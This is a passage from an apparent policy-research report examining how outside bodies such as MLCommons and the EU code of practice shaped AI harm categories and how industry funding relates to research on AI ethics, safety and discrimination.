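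The grades depend on what developers already achieve. MLCommons compares a chatbot's rate of bad replies with that of a reference system, based on the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A chatbot that does about as well as the reference is graded "Good". Only the top grade has a fixed limit, 0.1% bad replies. In the pilot, which used a similar method, the reference models gave unsafe replies to 3% of prompts about sex-related crimes and 0.3% of those about weapons. The same grade could therefore represent very different failure rates for different hazards, and chatbots could still get respectable grades on a hazard that every company handled badly.

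### Meta's filter and the MLCommons list

MLCommons wrote the harm definitions for its pilot but used the first version of Llama Guard to judge which replies met them. Llama Guard is a language model from Meta that checks whether a user's message or a chatbot's reply falls into a forbidden category. Its judgments were often wrong. Three people checked 1,320 of the replies, half of which Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, and agreed with 54% of the flags and 87% of the decisions to let a reply pass.

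For AILuminate, MLCommons replaced Llama Guard with a group of models that vote, partly because a single evaluator might favour its own developer's products. MLCommons keeps the exact models secret so that companies can't tune their chatbots to score well with them.

Meta adopted the MLCommons list. The original Llama Guard had six categories, including "criminal planning" and "violence and hate", according to the comparison by Vidgen and colleagues. Llama Guard 3 has 14, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Thirteen come from MLCommons, and Meta added one for abuse of tools that run computer code. The new categories include defamation, privacy and elections. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* shows that the next version still follows the MLCommons taxonomy. The outside list clearly changed Meta's working tool, though Meta staff had helped to write the list.

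Meta kept the headings but didn't always define them as AILuminate later did. The table compares AILuminate's definitions with those in Meta's *Llama Guard 3*.

| Category | What breaks AILuminate's rules | What breaks Llama Guard 3's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Advice on voting without a disclaimer, even if it is correct | Incorrect information about how elections work |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Advice without a disclaimer, even if it is correct | Any specialised advice |
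| Hate | Demeaning or dehumanising people for a sensitive personal characteristic | Hateful content about protected groups, and content that perpetuates negative stereotypes |
| Defamation | A verifiably false claim likely to injure a living person's reputation | Much the same |

If a chatbot gave the wrong date for an election but advised the user to check it, the response would pass AILuminate's test and fail Meta's. AILuminate's rule is easier to apply because a reviewer only has to look for a disclaimer, but it doesn't test whether the answer is accurate.

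Neither definition of defamation makes an exception for false claims that carry a disclaimer. Yet the chatbot rules that leaked from Meta in 2025 allowed the false article about a British royal if it had a disclaimer. They also allowed the paragraph on race and intelligence, which would break both lists' rules on hate. Meta offered the MLCommons categories to other developers in a customisable filter, while its own staff and contractors worked from looser rules.

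### Discrimination moves off the European list

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the code of practice explains how to meet them. The code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The code's list of systemic risks therefore has more legal weight than any list from MLCommons.

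The drafters published three drafts before the final text.

| Version | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six named risks | Not one of the six |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that every company must address, if large-scale and illegal | On a list of further risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not one of the four specified risks | Not one of the four specified risks |

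DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the draft's six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft moved automated AI research under loss of control.

Manipulation remained in the final text, but the drafters narrowed its definition early on. The first draft's definition included loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge", according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft general-purpose AI code of practice*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited it to large-scale manipulation that depends on a model's advanced abilities, with election interference as an example. That definition would be hard to apply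 to a chatbot pleading with one lonely man.

The move to the optional list had practical consequences. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that companies had to decide what level of each required risk would be unacceptable, but didn't have to do this for an optional risk they had chosen not to assess. Outside assessors only had to examine risks the company had identified, so they had no duty to look for discrimination if the company had left it out.

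The drafters argued that other laws, including the rest of the AI Act and EU data protection and online platform laws, deal better with discrimination and privacy. They also limited the optional risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. This limit has a basis in the Act, whose definition of systemic risk uses the same phrase. However, the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and a recital gives bias and discrimination as examples.

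The second draft may have made discrimination easier to remove. It tied manipulation to what advanced models can do, but attributed discrimination to their "propensities", or tendencies. Once the drafters required harms to be linked to advanced capabilities, manipulation qualified but discrimination did not seem to. CDT replied that discrimination is linked to those capabilities, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better but also showed more prejudice against it.

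CDT's objection to relying on other laws is stronger. If a small firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the AI Act requires the firm to manage the risk of discrimination, but only as far as it can through the tool's design or by providing adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the model, the firm may be unable to fix it and may know little about how the developer trained the model. The second draft had described this risk of discriminatory patterns passing from one model into many products.

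*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the final text as a compromise. The four specified risks are weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights came back as one of five broad types of risk, along with public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Companies must use these types to compile their own lists of possible risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but has much more freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

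### Who had access to the drafters

The process was formally open to many people. About 1,000 people and organisations joined, and the drafters received 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 responses to a survey on the first draft. Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups to additional workshops.

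Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded in an investigation published in April 2025 that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on" (Agence Europe, *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*). According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the groups said the companies with privileged access included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. In June the two groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Later that month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few American companies special access as the drafting ended.

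Companies also complained. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, in the German parliament's register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It described the working groups as "led by members of civil society", so each side seems to have thought the other was in charge. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025), the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

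Holding workshops for developers makes sense because they have to carry out the tests and know which ones are practical. But being able to fill in the same survey doesn't give a small charity the same influence as a company with a policy team in Brussels. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics but will be valuable for global governance* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty to be barriers.

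The chairs don't seem to have answered the charge of privileged access directly. In the second draft, they wrote that the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the code, had chosen them for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests". They again called themselves independent experts when they presented the final chapter, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Their independence doesn't rule out privileged access, because a drafter with no financial interest can still hear one side's arguments more often than the other's.

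The change on discrimination appeared in March 2025, so the special access that Nemitz and Oueslati described in June can't have caused it. Lobbying on the second draft could have, but Meta's complaint of overreach doesn't show that the company wanted discrimination removed. The drafters also disagreed with participants, and participants with one another, over whether the code should focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. Under Abbott's theory of professions, specialists in extreme risks might have won that argument without help from lobbyists.

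Public drafts sometimes include reasons for a deletion. The first EU draft required companies to send regulators the same risk report that they used for their own decisions. Some respondents objected that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff began it, and the drafters dropped the requirement. Their note in the second draft explains this but doesn't name the respondents, so the objection could have come from researchers protecting their work or from a company that wanted to keep its files private. MLCommons made its decisions by consensus, and its papers give even less detail about them, with no record of who opposed including bias or who gave way. Neither set of drafts records private meetings or phone calls.

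### Who signed

About 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). Google signed but warned that the code and the Act might slow AI development in Europe. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic. It listed xAI separately because xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the risk list.

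Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to find another way to show that it does. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised that for signatories it would concentrate on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines.

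The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to fine their developers until August 2026. No published decision appears to have tested the code's risk list yet. The first useful test would come if the Commission told a signatory that its own list wrongly omitted a harm.

### Do outside lists limit companies?

California chose a narrower definition than the EU. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

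- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This list doesn't include manipulation, so a model that swung an election would not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 unless it used a means such as hacking and caused enough damage. Discrimination would also fall outside the definition, however many people it affected.

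The lawmakers and drafters mostly chose risks that companies were already tracking. The EU's four specified risks are nearly the same as the four OpenAI tracked in 2023, and discrimination, the main addition in the early drafts, did not remain on the list. Edelman's theory would predict this, but governments and researchers had also been worrying about weapons and cyberattacks, so the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters copied OpenAI.

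A company can't remove a harm category from an outside list as easily as from its own. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the final text of the EU's code specified harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code and then put manipulation in its legal framework. If the companies had fully controlled the drafting, OpenAI would probably have kept manipulation out.

The code has had less effect on what OpenAI must do about manipulation, since the framework still sets no tiers for that risk. Similarly, Meta adopted 13 MLCommons categories in a filter but used different rules for its own chatbots. In both cases outsiders influenced the harm categories more than the decisions made under them, as one would expect from Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling. The Commission could change this for manipulation by asking each signatory how persuasive a model would have to be before the company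 withheld it.

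## Counts of research output, funding and company ties

People who draft lists of harms usually start from published research, as the MLCommons group did. A company that influenced which harms researchers study could therefore affect those lists without helping to draft them.

Money could have this effect in three ways. A company can choose which topics to fund, decide who may use its data and models and on what terms, or insist on approving papers before publication, as Google did with research on sensitive topics. Counts of grants, papers and sponsors are best at detecting the first, because grants and topics are publicly recorded. The counts don't include studies that researchers couldn't do because they lacked a company's data, or papers that a manager stopped.

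### Who funds academics

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, studied the computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' CVs and personal websites for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A broader count added professors who had worked for one of these companies, even as interns, or had received funding from one for their graduate studies. Professors counted as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

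| Professors | Total | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Working on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The percentages exclude people whose websites gave too little information, including 16 people in the ethics group, a third of its members. The share of the ethics group with direct funding would fall from 58% to 39% if none of those 16 had received it, and rise to 71% if all of them had. The 97% figure includes people whose only tie was an internship years earlier.

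Professors who worked on ethics were no more likely than AI professors in general to have received direct company funding. The companies seem to have funded AI research broadly rather than singling out ethicists.

Counting papers instead of careers gives a much smaller figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 and 9% in 2022. It also reports that public and non-profit bodies remain the main funders. Both results can be true because a professor who once won a Google award may have written dozens of papers without company money.

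Both figures could be too low if researchers don't declare their ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that authors differ over whether past funding, special access to data and collaboration count as competing interests. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the prominent research on social media had discernible ties to industry, often undisclosed, and that the research with ties favoured certain topics.

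Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the industry's lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. Historians know this because lawsuits made the industry's files public. No comparable files exist for technology companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that these companies intend to distort research. But the tobacco case suggests looking first for topics missing from the research, rather than for false results.

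### What companies publish

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, collected nearly six million peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022 from 100 leading universities and 1,771 companies with at least one American AI patent. They trained software to identify work on responsible AI, using papers from three specialist conferences as examples. They checked 500 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 92.4%.

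Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, 34.5% had published something on responsible AI. The 100 leading companies devoted a smaller share of their AI research to the subject than the 100 universities did, although IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities.

The researchers also compared the topics of 391 papers written only by company staff with those of 10,408 written only by academics. Company papers dealt more often with technical subjects such as explaining a model's decisions, and less often with human rights or the environment, as Metcalf, Moss and boyd's argument about technological solutionism would predict. However, part of the difference arises because universities employ philosophers, lawyers and sociologists, who would write about human rights whoever funded computer science.

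To find out whether products draw on this research, Ahmed and colleagues searched more than 32 million citations of research papers in American patents.

| Papers that patents cited, 2010–22 | Responsible AI | Other AI |
|---|---|---|
| With company authors | 88 | 7,532 |
| With university authors | 396 | 15,236 |

The gap exists partly because there are far fewer papers on responsible AI to cite. Patents are also a poor record of what companies decide not to do. Google Cloud had nothing to patent when it turned down the credit-scoring project, and neither did Twitter when it largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. IBM's free toolkit, which has more than 70 measures of fairness, wouldn't show up in these figures either. The patent data are good evidence that responsible AI research seldom feeds into inventions, but weak evidence about whether it changes what companies release.

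Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide newer figures in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which compares Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, and to help sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper according to how many of its authors each institution employed.

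Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. This reverses the ranking found by Ahmed and colleagues, probably because the newer study covers only five leading developers and includes work on alignment. Whether companies neglect "responsible" research therefore depends heavily on which topics count as responsible.

The companies focused on alignment and on testing models before release. The paper's analysis supports the claim that bias is far more prominent in academic work, but not the stronger claim in its summary that only academics still pay attention to bias.

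Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for harms and high-risk uses that arise once people are using a model, such as misinformation and medical advice. These accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. Only six company papers and 16 academic ones dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, so someone drafting a rule on companion chatbots would have found almost nothing useful in this sample. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the data end before OpenAI published its figures on emotional reliance in October 2025. Universities had neglected the subject too, so company money does not obviously explain the gap.

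### Catastrophic risks and social harms

The most recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro), used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. It separated catastrophic risks from discrimination and labour. "Safety" meant work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, much as it does in companies' severe-risk frameworks. Research on discrimination, privacy and other harms to people usually came under "ethics".

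Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. By then they outnumbered ethics papers, which had risen from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total. The table shows some of the main subjects over the six years.

| Main subject | Classified as | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 |
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | Safety | 761 |
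| Red-teaming (provoking bad behaviour to find weaknesses) | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Labour and data work | Ethics | 58 |
| Environmental and societal impact | Ethics | 33 |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | Safety | 28 |

Few papers were mainly about a catastrophic danger, so these figures don't support the idea that conference researchers have stopped studying discrimination to work on catastrophe. Many researchers in interpretability or alignment may still have had such a danger in mind. But the three largest safety subjects also help companies build reliable products, so either concern about catastrophe or commercial interest could explain their growth.

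Silva and Oduro are more concerned that safety research rarely mentions who gets hurt. Only 11% of safety abstracts referred to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Part of this contrast comes from their definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also looked at the words researchers used, and found that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a matter of safety. Discrimination can fit into a severe-risk framework, however. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which requires review by an independent AI ethics committee.

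Labour was the main subject of fewer than one paper in a thousand, and none of the company policies compared in 2024 had a category for disempowering workers. The count of papers isn't divided by employer or funder, so it can't show whether companies caused the shortage of research on labour.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers, drawn from many of the same conferences that Silva and Oduro used. They counted 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed, whereas Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly, including general work on robust and explainable models.

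They also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. A company that recruits mainly from one field will therefore probably hire people who have rarely worked with the other, which is likely to affect what it counts as a harm.

### Access and approval

Technology companies help fund FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing that exists partly to examine their products. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, list 11 sponsors for 2021, six of them technology companies. At least one member of the executive committee and nine members of the steering committee gave a technology company as their affiliation. The paper doesn't give the size of either committee, so these counts can't be converted to percentages.

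Its main evidence is a case study of Pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics let researchers from Northeastern University examine its source code, which outsiders couldn't normally see. The company helped fund the audit and set its scope, and four of the resulting paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. The auditors tested the software against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on hiring. Under this rule, an employer that selects 50% of the men who apply should select at least 40% of the women. The software passed, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

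The auditors disclosed these arrangements and wrote that the company had not altered their methods or results. Even if that is true, the agreed scope limited what they could find. For instance, passing the four-fifths rule doesn't show that the screening tasks identify people who would be good at the job. Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have been published if the software had failed, but they can't know that. They also disclose a social relationship with the founder of one of Pymetrics' competitors.

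Outside researchers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement to study a company from within. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval to publish. Company employees face limits too. One participant quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) said some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and cite reporting that the laboratory may be holding work back for competitive reasons. The figures can't show how many of the missing papers, if any, were about harm. The best evidence on how companies approve research for publication is still the leaked instruction to Google's researchers to "strike a positive tone". Abdalla and Abdalla cite the same leak, so their paper doesn't add a second case.

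### The case for company research

Company researchers have done some of the most influential work on AI's harms. Ahmed and colleagues examined the 50 most-cited papers from three responsible AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Half had at least one author from a company, and six had only company authors. A highly cited paper isn't necessarily critical of anyone, but Google employees helped write "Stochastic Parrots", and DeepMind staff wrote the taxonomy that many outside researchers now use.

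Companies also hold data that nobody else has. Only OpenAI, for example, could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance in a given week. A rule against working with companies would keep academics from studying many of the harms that most need it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access to company systems, and they want laws that give independent researchers that access.

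A grant does not prove that the recipient changed a conclusion. A company may fund researchers because they do good work or because they already agree with the company. Funding people for their agreement is still a problem, because researchers with convenient views would get more students and computing power than their critics, even if they were all honest.

Medical researchers have gone beyond counting grants and compared the results of company-funded and independent drug trials. According to the reviews cited by Young and colleagues, company-funded trials more often favoured the sponsor. None of the AI studies described here compares the results of company-funded and independent research. Google has itself argued that funding matters, questioning a campaign group's research because a competitor, Oracle, had paid for it.

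### Applying the test for capture

A company can capture only a body that is meant to check it. Computer science departments don't have that job, though governments often treat their professors as independent experts. The FAccT conference comes closer to having that role.

The counts give some evidence of dependence. Many professors at four elite universities have received company money, and technology companies help to fund and run FAccT. But the counts mostly leave out the size of a grant and what would happen if it stopped. These details matter because a professor with one small award from Microsoft hardly depends on the company.

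None of the counts shows that anyone's conclusions changed, which the test also requires. Company influence could explain the differences in topic, but so could different skills, different access to data and honest disagreement about which harms matter. The Pymetrics audit is stronger evidence of dependence than any of the percentages. It shows that a company limited what researchers could examine, but not that a finding changed. Google's recommendation paper shows changed text, but Google's own employees wrote it, so it wasn't an outside check on the company.

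In 2022 FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures, with an optional section asking what part an employer or funder played at each stage of research and publication. If enough authors complete it, researchers could compare the conclusions of papers that a company had to approve with those of papers on the same harm that no company saw in advance.
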